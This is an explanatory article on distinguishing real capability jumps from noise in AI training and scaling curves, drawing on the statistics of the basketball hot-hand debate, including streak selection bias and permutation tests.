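# Telling real capability jumps from noise in AI evaluation curves

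## What a sudden gain looks like, and why basketball statistics bear on it

An AI model's score on a test can rise sharply between one stage of training and the next, or between a smaller model and a larger one. The rise may mean that the model has acquired a new ability, or it may be an accident of which questions the test contained or when the developers measured. Telling these apart is a statistical problem, and researchers worked through much of it in an older dispute about basketball players who seem to "get hot".

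Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps. At intervals, developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. To track progress, they run a checkpoint on a test, a fixed set of questions or problems called items, and record the share of correct answers. An evaluation curve plots such scores against training steps or model size.

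Many tests are multiple-choice, so random guessing scores above zero. MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers tracked accuracy on a fixed subset of MMLU. Early checkpoints scored close to 25%, and accuracy rose only later.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, plotted a much sharper curve. They tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on a single prompt that counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, so the right continuation is 9. For each checkpoint, they plotted the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. It stays very small through the early part of training and then shoots up between two neighbouring checkpoints. This is an obvious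 example of a jump, which is a rise between neighbouring points that is large compared with the rest of the curve.

Most curves are messier. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), models of three sizes were scored on choosing between two names. Their scores fell below the 50% expected from guessing, then recovered. A plot that started at the bottom of that dip would show a steep climb, but part of the climb would only be recovery from the earlier fall.

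### Many checkpoints or a few model sizes

Sudden rises appear in two settings, which offer quite different evidence. A single training run can provide many data points. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so a score that rises by accident will usually fall again within the next few checkpoints.

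A curve across model sizes may have only five or six points, each from a separately trained model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that researchers usually plot a single run per size. If one of those runs went unusually well or badly by chance, such as through its random starting weights, readers can't tell from the plot.

The same ability can look abrupt when plotted against model size and gradual when plotted over training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints from OPT, a family of models from Meta, at six sizes between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They picked six tasks on which the finished models showed a sudden gain with size. During training, the models improved on those tasks gradually, though with large fluctuations from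 step to step. Part of the abruptness therefore came from the wide spacing of the sizes. The largest of these models is almost six times the size of the next largest, so any change between them appears in the plot as a single jump.

That finding seems at odds with the Pythia curve, which rose abruptly over training too. Some of the difference is probably due to what the two groups measured. Xia and colleagues scored whole tasks with many items, whereas Baherwani and colleagues followed single prompts, partly because the timing of the jump varied slightly between prompts. When scores on many items jump at different training steps, their average rises gradually.

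### Claims of emergence

Sudden gains became famous through claims based on comparing a few model sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Those of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Another example was MMLU, where models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer in three model families did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did far better.

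Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed. On 14 tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance, while two other models, each more than twice its size, scored near chance. Better data or a different design may explain the difference. A plot that puts several model families on one axis mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between them. The list of claimed abilities still grew quickly, and Wei collected them in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

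Many came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 authors from 132 institutions assembled, with Aarohi Srivastava as first author. Tasks that drew mainly on knowledge improved gradually with size, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the 450, and the breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or with brittle scoring. To sort tasks into these groups, the BIG-bench authors defined two measures, which Zhao and colleagues write out. Take the scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size. The overall gain is

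$$I(y) = \operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i),$$

that is, the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came at a smaller model than the lowest. Linearity $L$ and breakthroughness $B$ divide this gain by two different notions of a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

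One huge step inflates the mean of the squared steps and hardly touches the median. A curve that gains everything in one step therefore gets a low $L$ and a high $B$. Some invented scores for five model sizes show how this works out:

| Curve | Scores (%) | $L$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Late jump | 10, 11, 10, 12, 70 | 2.1 | 37.9 |
| Late jump, noisier start | 10, 13, 9, 12, 70 | 2.1 | 17.3 |

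The last two rows describe nearly the same event, yet a variation of a few points among the small models cuts breakthroughness by more than half. The measures also ignore absolute size. Shrinking every step tenfold leaves both values unchanged, so a six-point rise can have the same $B$ as a sixty-point one. Neither formula includes the number of items in the test. The measures describe the shape of a curve but don't indicate whether chance could have produced it. Xia and colleagues found them insufficient even for sorting tasks by shape, so they also checked the curves by eye.

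As of 2026, the dispute over emergence is unresolved. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, and in 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence is a mirage created by the choice of metric. That explanation fits some cases but not others. The Pythia curve, for instance, jumps even though it plots a probability, which has no pass mark. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the metric created the jump, the jump is a critical transition seen in a system of limited size, or the model formed a new internal mechanism. Zhao and colleagues add that chance differences between training runs can make one curve abrupt and another smooth. It is now more useful to ask which explanation fits a given jump than to seek a general verdict on emergence.

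### Chance, explained with coins

Answering it takes five ideas from statistics, and a coin is enough to explain all of them.

Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the coin is fair and only luck moved the count away from 50. For two neighbouring checkpoints, the usual null hypothesis is that the model's ability did not change between them.

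The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For $n$ flips of a coin with probability $p$ of heads, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 flips of a fair coin, that is 5 percentage points, so 60 heads is two standard errors above the expected 50. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points takes 400 flips. Test items behave in much the same way, so a score from a short test is imprecise.

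A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 flips about 2.8% of the time, so the p-value for 60 heads is about 0.028. People often misread this as a 2.8% probability that the coin is fair. A coin from somebody's pocket is very probably fair even after 60 heads, because biased coins are so rare.

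A permutation test gets a p-value by reshuffling the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in its first ten flips and 8 times in its next ten, and we want to test whether somebody swapped the coin halfway. If nobody did, every order of the 20 results is equally likely. We therefore shuffle the results many times and count how often the last ten contain 8 or more heads. This happens in about 3.5% of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.035. The test doesn't require knowing how often the coin lands heads, so we can also use it on a model whose true success rate is unknown.

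Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose the onlooker calls a coin biased if it gives at least 59 heads in 100 flips, which a fair coin does about 4% of the time. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time reaches that threshold in about 62% of attempts, so the test misses the bias more than a third of the time. With only 20 flips, a similarly strict threshold is 15 heads, which the same biased coin reaches about 13% of the time. Finding no bias in 20 flips is therefore almost no evidence against a bias of this size.

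### The comparison with basketball

Basketball players and fans have long believed in the hot hand, a raised chance of scoring after a run of successful shots. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded in 1985 that the belief was an illusion, but about three decades later other researchers found that a bias in the 1985 method had hidden evidence for the hot hand. Like a basketball spectator, an AI developer who sees a run of good results in a noisy sequence wants to know whether the underlying ability changed. Both notice the run because it is striking, but striking runs are common even by chance. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the chance of getting five heads in a row somewhere is about 81%.

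The developer has a large advantage over the basketball statistician because he can test a saved checkpoint later on a thousand new items, while a player cannot retake last night's shot.

One of the two ways to get the answer wrong is to see a change that is not there. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models that had first trained on artificial data with models that had not. In one comparison, testing only the last checkpoint, at training step 10,000, would have suggested that the artificial data brought a gain of 2.93 points. Averaged over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the difference was −0.28 points, and only two of the six favoured the artificial data.

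The opposite error is to dismiss a real change or rule one out too early. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. As Wei and colleagues recount, PaLM later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed, so more scale was enough to overcome what had looked like a limit of the design.

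Both errors damage forecasts. Scaling laws, formulas relating a model's average prediction error to its size and training data, work well for overall performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that sudden transitions make this kind of extrapolation unreliable for individual abilities. A forecaster who mistakes noise for a transition will expect abilities that never arrive, and one who mistakes a transition for noise will keep predicting no improvement after improvement has begun. These abilities may be dangerous, since risks could also emerge suddenly with scale.

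Safety testing during training raises the same problem, with less time to decide. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which developers measure a worrying capability at successive checkpoints, fix an acceptable range in advance, and step in when a score leaves that range, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the training data. No published system yet carries out the whole procedure at scale. Developers who try it will have to decide whether a score outside the range reflects a real change in the capability or just noise. A false alarm wastes computing time, while missing a real change lets the capability develop further. Stella Biderman and colleagues faced a similar choice in 2023 when forecasting which passages a language model would memorise from its training data. They argued for catching as many as possible, because a false alarm wastes only a small trial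 run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage.

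## What the hot-hand debate found

### The 1985 experiment

Basketball fans who believe in the hot hand expect it to be large. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky asked 100 fans at Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), the researchers tested whether real players shoot this way.

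Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky took part of their data from professional games, where the hot hand is hard to isolate because opponents may guard a player more closely after a few hits, and a confident player may try harder shots. Their main test was therefore a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell's men's and women's teams. Each player shot from a distance where he or she would make about half of the shots. Most took 100 shots, though three of the men took 90, 75 and 50.

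For each player, the researchers compared the success rate on shots taken right after three or more hits in a row with the rate right after three or more misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%. The researchers assumed that a steady shooter, whose chance of scoring never changes, would show no difference on average. A paired t-test, which checks whether the players' average difference is further from zero than luck would explain, gave a p-value of .49, so the gap could easily be luck.

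Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that if people see streaks in random sequences, the belief will persist however much basketball they watch, because every game gives them more random sequences to misread. Their view became the academic consensus.

### Three flips of a coin

The mistake was the assumption that a steady shooter shows no difference on average. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that it is false, and their simplest example needs only a fair coin. Flip it three times, write down the result of every flip that comes right after a head, and work out the share of heads among the flips written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

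| Sequence | Flips right after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The share can be calculated for six sequences. Those shares add up to 2.5, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair.

The eight flips in the middle column are evenly split, with four heads and four tails. The shortfall appears because the average gives each sequence equal weight, however many flips it contributes. HHH supplies two heads but has no more weight than THT, which supplies one tail. Gilovich and his colleagues averaged in the same way, calculating a percentage for each player and then taking the mean across players.

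In a finite sequence, the success rate measured after streaks of successes tends to fall below the true rate, which Miller and Sanjurjo call streak selection bias. They show that someone could make money from it by selling a lottery ticket that pays \$10 if more than half of the flips right after a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. The seller flips a fair coin four times, and starts again if the share is exactly half or if no flip follows a head. The ticket looks worth \$5, but only four of the ten equally likely sequences that settle the bet win, so it is worth \$4.

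### Why a miss is likelier to be picked

Miller and Sanjurjo prove the result for sequences of any length by treating the average as a random draw. A shot is eligible if it comes right after a streak of $k$ hits. Someone draws a sequence at random from those with at least one eligible shot, then randomly draws one of its eligible shots. The probability that this shot is a hit equals the expected success rate after streaks.

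Now take one particular shot, number $t$, and suppose that the $k$ shots before it were all hits. By Bayes' rule, which tells how evidence should change a probability, the odds that shot $t$ is a hit, once we know that it was the one drawn, are

$$\frac{P(\text{hit} \mid t \text{ drawn})}{P(\text{miss} \mid t \text{ drawn})} = \frac{P(t \text{ drawn} \mid \text{hit})}{P(t \text{ drawn} \mid \text{miss})} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

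where $p$ is the shooter's true success rate. If the draw favoured neither hits nor misses, the first fraction on the right would be 1 and there would be no bias.

In fact it is below 1. If shot $t$ is a hit, the streak continues, so shot $t+1$ can also be drawn. If shot $t$ is a miss, the streak ends and none of the next $k$ shots can be drawn. Shot $t$ is therefore more likely to be drawn if it is a miss, because fewer other shots are eligible. The only exception is the last shot of the sequence, which the bias does not affect because no shots follow it.

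In the three-flip example, suppose the first flip is a head, which makes the second eligible. If the second is a tail, it is the only eligible flip and is always drawn. If it is a head, the third flip is also eligible, and the second is drawn only half the time. So when the second flip is drawn, it is twice as likely to be a tail as a head, and the probability of a head is 1/3. When the third flip is drawn, the probability is 1/2, because there is no later flip that its outcome could make eligible. Each of these flips is drawn half the time, so the overall probability of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

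Berkson's paradox, a much older statistical trap that Miller and Sanjurjo discuss in their *Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"* (2018), has the same structure. Imagine two unrelated diseases, each affecting half of the population, and a hospital that admits only people with at least one of them. A third of these patients have both. The hospital excludes people with neither disease, just as the coin experiment excludes sequences that begin with two tails. In both cases, the selection creates a negative relationship between things that are independent.

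### How large the bias is

For streaks of a single hit, the bias has an exact formula. If a sequence of $n$ shots contains $n_1$ hits, the expected success rate right after a hit is

$$\frac{n_1-1}{n-1}.$$

The hit that made the shot eligible has used up one of the hits, leaving $n_1-1$ among the other $n-1$ shots. With 50 hits in 100 shots, the expected rate is 49/99, or 49.5%. When only the true rate $p$ is known, averaging over the possible numbers of hits gives

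$$E = \frac{\left[p - \dfrac{1-(1-p)^n}{n}\right]\dfrac{n}{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^{n-1}}.$$

For three flips of a fair coin this is again 5/12. The bias also raises the success rate after misses, so both effects lower the difference between the rate after hits and the rate after misses. For streaks of one, the expected difference over $n$ shots is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the shooter's ability. Over 100 shots, that is about one percentage point, which would hardly have mattered to the 1985 study.

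The bias is much larger for longer streaks, partly because a streak of three uses up three hits instead of one. Miller and Sanjurjo show that overlap between streaks adds a stronger effect. A run of five hits contains several streaks of three, and the eligible shots are concentrated in the sequences where the run continued. They have no simple exact formula for these cases, but a computer can calculate the bias by building up the possible sequences one shot at a time. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%, which is 15 points below the true 50%.

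The Cornell comparison used streaks of three. For a player who makes half of 100 shots, the expected difference between the two success rates is −8 points. For 40 shots, it is −20 points. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 shots by a steady 50% shooter and measured the bias for several streak lengths, along with its effect on a test that ignores it:

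| Streak length | Expected difference, after hits minus after misses (points) | How often a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.9% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | −8.0 | 2.0% |
| 4 | −17.7 | 1.0% |

A test that wrongly rejects steady shooting less than 5% of the time also misses more real hot hands. Ritzwoller and Romano approximate the bias for a 50% shooter as $-(2^k-1)/n$, where $k$ is the streak length and $n$ is the number of shots. The bias roughly doubles with each hit added to the streak and halves when the sequence is twice as long. The approximation somewhat understates the bias for long streaks in short sequences, giving −17.5 points instead of −20 for streaks of three in 40 shots.

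The bias disappears in very long sequences. A researcher could also avoid it by recording shots until a fixed number have followed streaks, instead of stopping after a fixed total number of shots.

### The 2018 reanalysis

Miller and Sanjurjo first repeated the 1985 calculation on the original data and got the same p-value of .49. They then calculated that steady shooters, in a design that aimed for 100 shots at a 50% success rate, would be expected to shoot 8 percentage points worse after hits than after misses. The Cornell players averaged 49% after hits and 45% after misses, a difference of +4 points, which is 12 points above the expected difference for steady shooters.

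A more careful version calculates the bias separately for each player from their success rate and number of shots. It excludes one woman because she never took a shot after three straight hits. For the other 25 players, the average difference rises from +3 percentage points to +13, with a standard error of 4.7. Miller and Sanjurjo compare this to the 12-point gap between the median and best three-point shooters in the 2015–16 NBA season.

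In the paper's table, the correction also raises the number of streaky players, those with a positive difference, from 15 to 19 out of 25. If each player's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 19 or more would be positive less than 1% of the time. Tested individually, five players show a statistically significant hot hand at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

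These figures depend on subtracting the right amount of bias, so Miller and Sanjurjo also ran permutation tests on each player's hits and misses. The reshuffled sequences have the same length and number of hits as the original, so they carry the same bias and the test needs no separate correction. The average difference was again significant at the 1% level, and five players again stood out. Ritzwoller and Romano later proved that only a permutation test can have exactly the stated false-alarm rate whatever the shooter's true success rate.

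Another way to avoid the bias is to pool all players' shots before calculating percentages, which gives a difference of 17 percentage points. But pooling introduces an error in the opposite direction. Good shooters take most of the shots that follow three hits, and weak shooters take most of those that follow three misses, so differences in ability look like streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo adjusted for each player's ability, corrected the bias that this adjustment brings back, and got a difference of 13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8.

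The choice of streak length matters more. Counting from two hits gives a difference of 5.4 points, and counting from four gives 10 points with a p-value of .07. Miller and Sanjurjo prefer three, partly because psychologists have found that people usually see a streak beginning at the third success. They also argue that their estimate is conservative, since three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot.

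Miller and Sanjurjo looked at other shooting experiments as well. One repeated the Cornell design with Olympic players who took 40 shots each. Two had far more shots per player: a 1979 experiment with six former college players and Miller and Sanjurjo's own work with Spanish semi-professionals. They also collected 28 years of results from the NBA's three-point contest, where an earlier analysis of four years had found no hot hand.

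| Players | Shots per player | Corrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players | mostly 100 | +13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| Former college players | 540 | +7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | +4 |

All five estimates are positive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hot hand is an illusion. But the estimate for the Olympic players is positive only because of the correction; their raw difference was −2 points. The estimates are also smaller in experiments with more shots per player. We can't explain that pattern from five experiments with different players and conditions, but I would trust the small estimates from the players with the longest records more than the +18.

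### Shooter 109

If 26 steady shooters are each tested for streakiness at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look streaky is about 74%. In 1985, Gilovich and his colleagues found a significant result for one player but discounted it because "we might expect one significant result out of 26 by chance".

Ritzwoller and Romano checked whether that explanation was good enough. They ran permutation tests on every player, using a much stricter threshold to keep the chance of even one false alarm across the whole group at 5%. The most extreme player needed a p-value below about .002 to pass. Only one player, labeled Shooter 109 in the dataset, passed consistently across the statistics they tried. His p-value was .0001 on the simplest statistic, which compares shots after a hit with shots after a miss.

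He missed his first nine shots. Soon afterwards he made 16 of 17, then missed 15 of 18, then made 16 in a row. Luck is a poor explanation for these streaks, even for the most extreme of 26 players, so at least one player was not a steady shooter.

Ritzwoller and Romano argue that the evidence for streakiness in the Cornell data seems confined to Shooter 109. They ran eight tests of whether all the players were steady, using four streak lengths and two ways of measuring the difference. Four of the eight were significant at the 5% level when Shooter 109 was included. Without him, only the comparison of shots after three hits with shots after three misses was significant.

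That surviving test is the one at the centre of the dispute. A reader who accepts that Gilovich and his colleagues had already singled out this comparison can still reject steady shooting without Shooter 109. But if the streak length was open to choice, the test is one significant result in eight, which is weak evidence. Leaving out Shooter 109 affects the size of the estimate less than its significance. He matches the ninth man in Miller and Sanjurjo's table, whose corrected difference is 56 points, and without that man the average corrected difference falls from 13 points to about 11.

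It is unclear whether 11 or 13 points is believable. Ritzwoller and Romano doubt that a player's ability varies more from moment to moment than it does across the NBA. They therefore imagined a group in which half the players are streaky. A streaky player's success rate rises by 3.8 points after three hits and falls by 3.8 points after three misses. They chose 3.8 points because it is half the interquartile range of NBA players' shooting percentages in 2018–19, and they consider it a generous upper limit.

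The average gap across streaky and steady players in this imagined group is also 3.8 points, smaller than the 4.7-point standard error of the Cornell estimate. None of the four experiments examined had an adequate chance of detecting a gap of that size. The data therefore can't show whether the typical hot hand is small or large.

Both sides compare the effect with differences between NBA players but reach opposite conclusions. Miller and Sanjurjo consider the hot hand important because a 13-point effect matches the gap between an average shooter and the best. Ritzwoller and Romano find a swing that large within one player implausible, so they think the estimate is probably due in large part to noise and one remarkable afternoon. The Cornell dataset alone is too small to settle the disagreement.

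### Whether people still overestimate streaks

Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, accepts the bias and calls its discovery brilliant, but still believes that people commit the hot-hand fallacy. By this he means that they overestimate the hot hand, even if it is real. For example, a player might improve from 45% to 50% after a couple of hits while spectators believe he has improved to 60%.

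Simonsohn's first evidence comes from free throws, the unguarded shots that referees award after a foul. The fans in the 1985 survey expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a difference of 8 percentage points. The 1985 analysis found no difference in professional games, and Simonsohn puts the estimates from later, larger studies between 0 and 2 points. These analyses compare only the first and second shots of a pair, so they avoid the bias that overlapping streaks create.

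Miller and Sanjurjo had already objected that free throws are a poor test for a hot hand, since one successful free throw is hardly a streak. Simonsohn replies that free throws are useful for detecting the fallacy for that very reason, because people expect streaks even where there is little reason to.

His other evidence comes from bets that the Cornell players made before each of their own shots. Making one shot had a correlation of .40 with betting on the next and .05 with making it. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) In the later experiment with Olympic players, the figures were .45 and .06. Over 100 shots, streak selection bias is only about one percentage point for streaks of one, far too little to explain the gap.

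To show how extreme .40 is, Simonsohn simulated an unrealistically streaky player. After a miss, this player shoots 37.6%, the lowest percentage of any NBA player in the 2019–20 season. His percentage rises with each consecutive hit, reaching 74.2%, the highest that season, after three in a row. Even this player would produce an average correlation of only .17.

In a response that Simonsohn printed below his article, Miller and Sanjurjo said that Gilovich and many later researchers had used "overperceive" to mean seeing something that does not exist, not just overrating something real. On this view, Simonsohn is defending a milder claim than the famous one. Miller and Sanjurjo also called the bets "only minimally informative" about how likely the players thought a hit was.

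The second answer is persuasive because of how the 1985 researchers set up the bets. As Ritzwoller and Romano describe the rules, a high bet won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, while a low bet won 2 cents or lost 1. The high bet is better whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 50%, and the researchers had placed the players where they would make about 50% of their shots. A player whose estimate rose from 49.9% to 50.1% after a hit would have good reason to switch from the low bet to the high one, so tiny changes in belief could cause large swings in betting.

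Simonsohn doubts that people bet so mechanically. In other experiments, people who think something has a 60% chance tend to predict it about 60% of the time. He adds that the strong correlation appeared even among players whose success rates were far from 50%, for whom a tiny change in belief would not have changed which bet was better.

The survey offers a rough check on this argument. If about half of the shots are hits and about half of the bets are high, a correlation of .40 means that players bet high about 40 points more often after a hit than after a miss. But when researchers asked fans directly about a 50% shooter, the fans' estimates of his chances were only 19 points higher after a hit than after a miss. Although fans are not players, this suggests that the bets exaggerate beliefs, perhaps by a factor of two. Even 19 points is well above the roughly 5-point gap in the shooting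 data. However, Ritzwoller and Romano warn that questions about imaginary players are unreliable and that the wording may have hinted at the expected answer.

There is also some evidence that people can recognise a hot hand. In 1985, Gilovich and his colleagues tested each bettor separately and concluded that bets on shots did not predict which ones would go in. In *A Visible (Hot) Hand?*, Miller and Sanjurjo combined the bettors and found that the bets did predict this, with players' shooting percentage about 7 percentage points higher on shots that bettors expected to go in. They attribute the original conclusion to tests with too little power and to misread effect sizes.

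In their experiment with Spanish semi-professionals, players also ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits. The rankings agreed fairly well with results from shooting sessions the players had not watched. Neither result shows whether people judge the size of the effect correctly, since a player could rank his teammates accurately and still greatly overestimate how much they improve.

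### What is settled about basketball

Streak selection bias is mathematically proven, and nobody in this exchange disputes it. The main 1985 test compared players with the wrong baseline, so its failure to find a difference was not evidence that the hot hand is an illusion. Shooter 109's results also make it very hard to argue that every player's shots always behave like coin flips.

It is still unclear how common or how strong the hot hand is. Games provide far more shots than experiments, but defenders and shot choice also affect the results. In the 1985 game data, players shot slightly worse after several hits. Miller and Sanjurjo report that this drop disappeared in later studies that even partly accounted for defensive pressure and shot location. Raw shooting percentages from games can therefore hide a hot hand of unknown size.

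The evidence that people exaggerate streaks is better than the evidence on the effect's average size, but it isn't conclusive. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, argues that two of the three main findings from 1985 survive: fans greatly overrate the hot hand, and people see one even in random sequences. The free-throw figures support the first finding, at least for free throws. For ordinary shots, nobody has yet measured belief and reality on the same scale with enough data. Ritzwoller and Romano propose a large controlled experiment in which observers would state the probability of a hit before every shot and receive a reward based on how well that probability fits the outcome.

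## State the claim and choose what to count

"The model jumped" can mean that two checkpoints differ on some kind of item, that one training run's curve contains a lasting step, or that a training recipe reliably produces the gain. Evidence that settles one claim may be almost irrelevant to another, so developers need to decide which claim they are making before choosing a statistic.

### Two checkpoints, one run or a whole recipe

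Showing that two checkpoints differ takes many items of the relevant kind and, ideally, several attempts at each. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) made this kind of comparison between two finished models, Qwen 2.5 7B and its successor, Qwen 3 8B. Each model made ten attempts at each of 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

The overall score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but 306 items improved and 254 got worse, each by more than Cacioli's allowance for noise. Qwen 3, the newer model, did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law. A claim that it is better should therefore name the kind of item.

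Cacioli uses the same allowance for noise on every item, and it is too small for borderline ones. In the Qwen comparison, a difference of two answers out of ten is enough to count as a change. If a model gets an item right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. But the median shift among the changed items was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to be luck.

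A single attempt per item is much less reliable. In a similar comparison of two Llama models, Cacioli found that testing each item once flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed over ten attempts. It also missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed.

Even a perfect measurement of two checkpoints cannot show a lasting step in the curve, because scores fluctuate during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points within the final 30 checkpoints. A rise of 1.5 points between two of those checkpoints could be a real difference between two sets of weights and still disappear by the next checkpoint. To claim a step, developers need several checkpoints on each side of it and an estimate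 of the usual fluctuation.

Researchers often look for jumps with a changepoint algorithm. One called PELT divides a series into stretches of similar values and penalizes each boundary so that it does not split the series at every small fluctuation. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to an index of internal processing, measured at 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. In the model with 410 million parameters, the index averaged 39.6 before training step 256 and 66.0 from then on, but PELT found no significant jump in the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

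A changepoint shows only that the series began to behave differently around a certain point. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) goes further and interprets a changepoint as a "qualitative transition" in a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies groups of interacting models, applies a stricter standard, counting a boundary as a transition only if another measurement changes with it.

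A claim about a training procedure needs repeated training runs, and adding more test items cannot make up for having only one run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a finding about one model from a finding about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled both the runs and the test items, since an unusual set of either could produce the result.

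Repeated runs can also support a claim about timing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports five runs in which several measures changed together during the same stretch of training. For example, the average length of the correct words the models produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. In contrast, Baherwani and colleagues tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on their counting prompt. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at different training steps. At those sizes, the recipe reliably produces the ability by the end of training, but not at any particular step.

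### Fix the size, span and persistence in advance

A usable definition of a jump specifies how many points the score must rise, how much training the rise may take, and how long the score must stay up. For example, a rise might count as a jump if it takes no more than 2,000 training steps and the average score over the five checkpoints after it is at least 4 points higher than the average over the five before it.

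Developers should write this down before they look at the curve, because small changes in the criterion can produce very different answers. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, the number of changepoints fell from 22 to 12 to 5 in one series and from 17 to 5 to 3 in another as the penalty for each boundary increased. Anyone who has already seen the plot can pick a penalty that keeps the jump they want and removes inconvenient ones. Streak length was a similar choice in the Cornell basketball data, where the estimated hot hand was more than twice as large for streaks of three as for streaks of two.

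Researchers should state the span and the persistence in training steps as well as checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* required every stretch to contain at least three checkpoints, but most of its checkpoints came at doubling intervals. The first three cover steps 0 to 2, while the last three cover steps 32,000 to 143,000. The rule therefore requires far more persistence late in training than early on.

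How long a gain must last to count depends on what might have caused it. *Hubble* (2025), a project on memorisation, describes models whose training data included examples from a paraphrase test, each repeated 256 times. Accuracy on those examples rose until the models had seen all the copies, then declined. If the criterion were only a few high scores in a row, that peak could be counted as a lasting ability.

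Developers often start thinking about jumps only after noticing one, when it is too late to choose a criterion for that curve in advance. They can still choose one before collecting new evidence, such as results on new items or from a second training run. Otherwise, the analysis has to correct for the search that found the jump.

### How often a pass follows a pass

The most direct way to apply the basketball research is to treat each test item as a player. The developer scores the item pass or fail at every checkpoint and measures how often a pass follows a pass.

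Streak selection bias applies here unchanged. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of passing an item at each of 20 checkpoints. By the formula for streaks of one, the expected pass rate is 9/19 (about .474) right after a pass and about .526 right after a fail. A developer who averaged these rates over a thousand such items would find the pass rate about 5 points higher after fails than after passes. The model would seem to keep forgetting what it had just learned, even though its chance of passing never changed.

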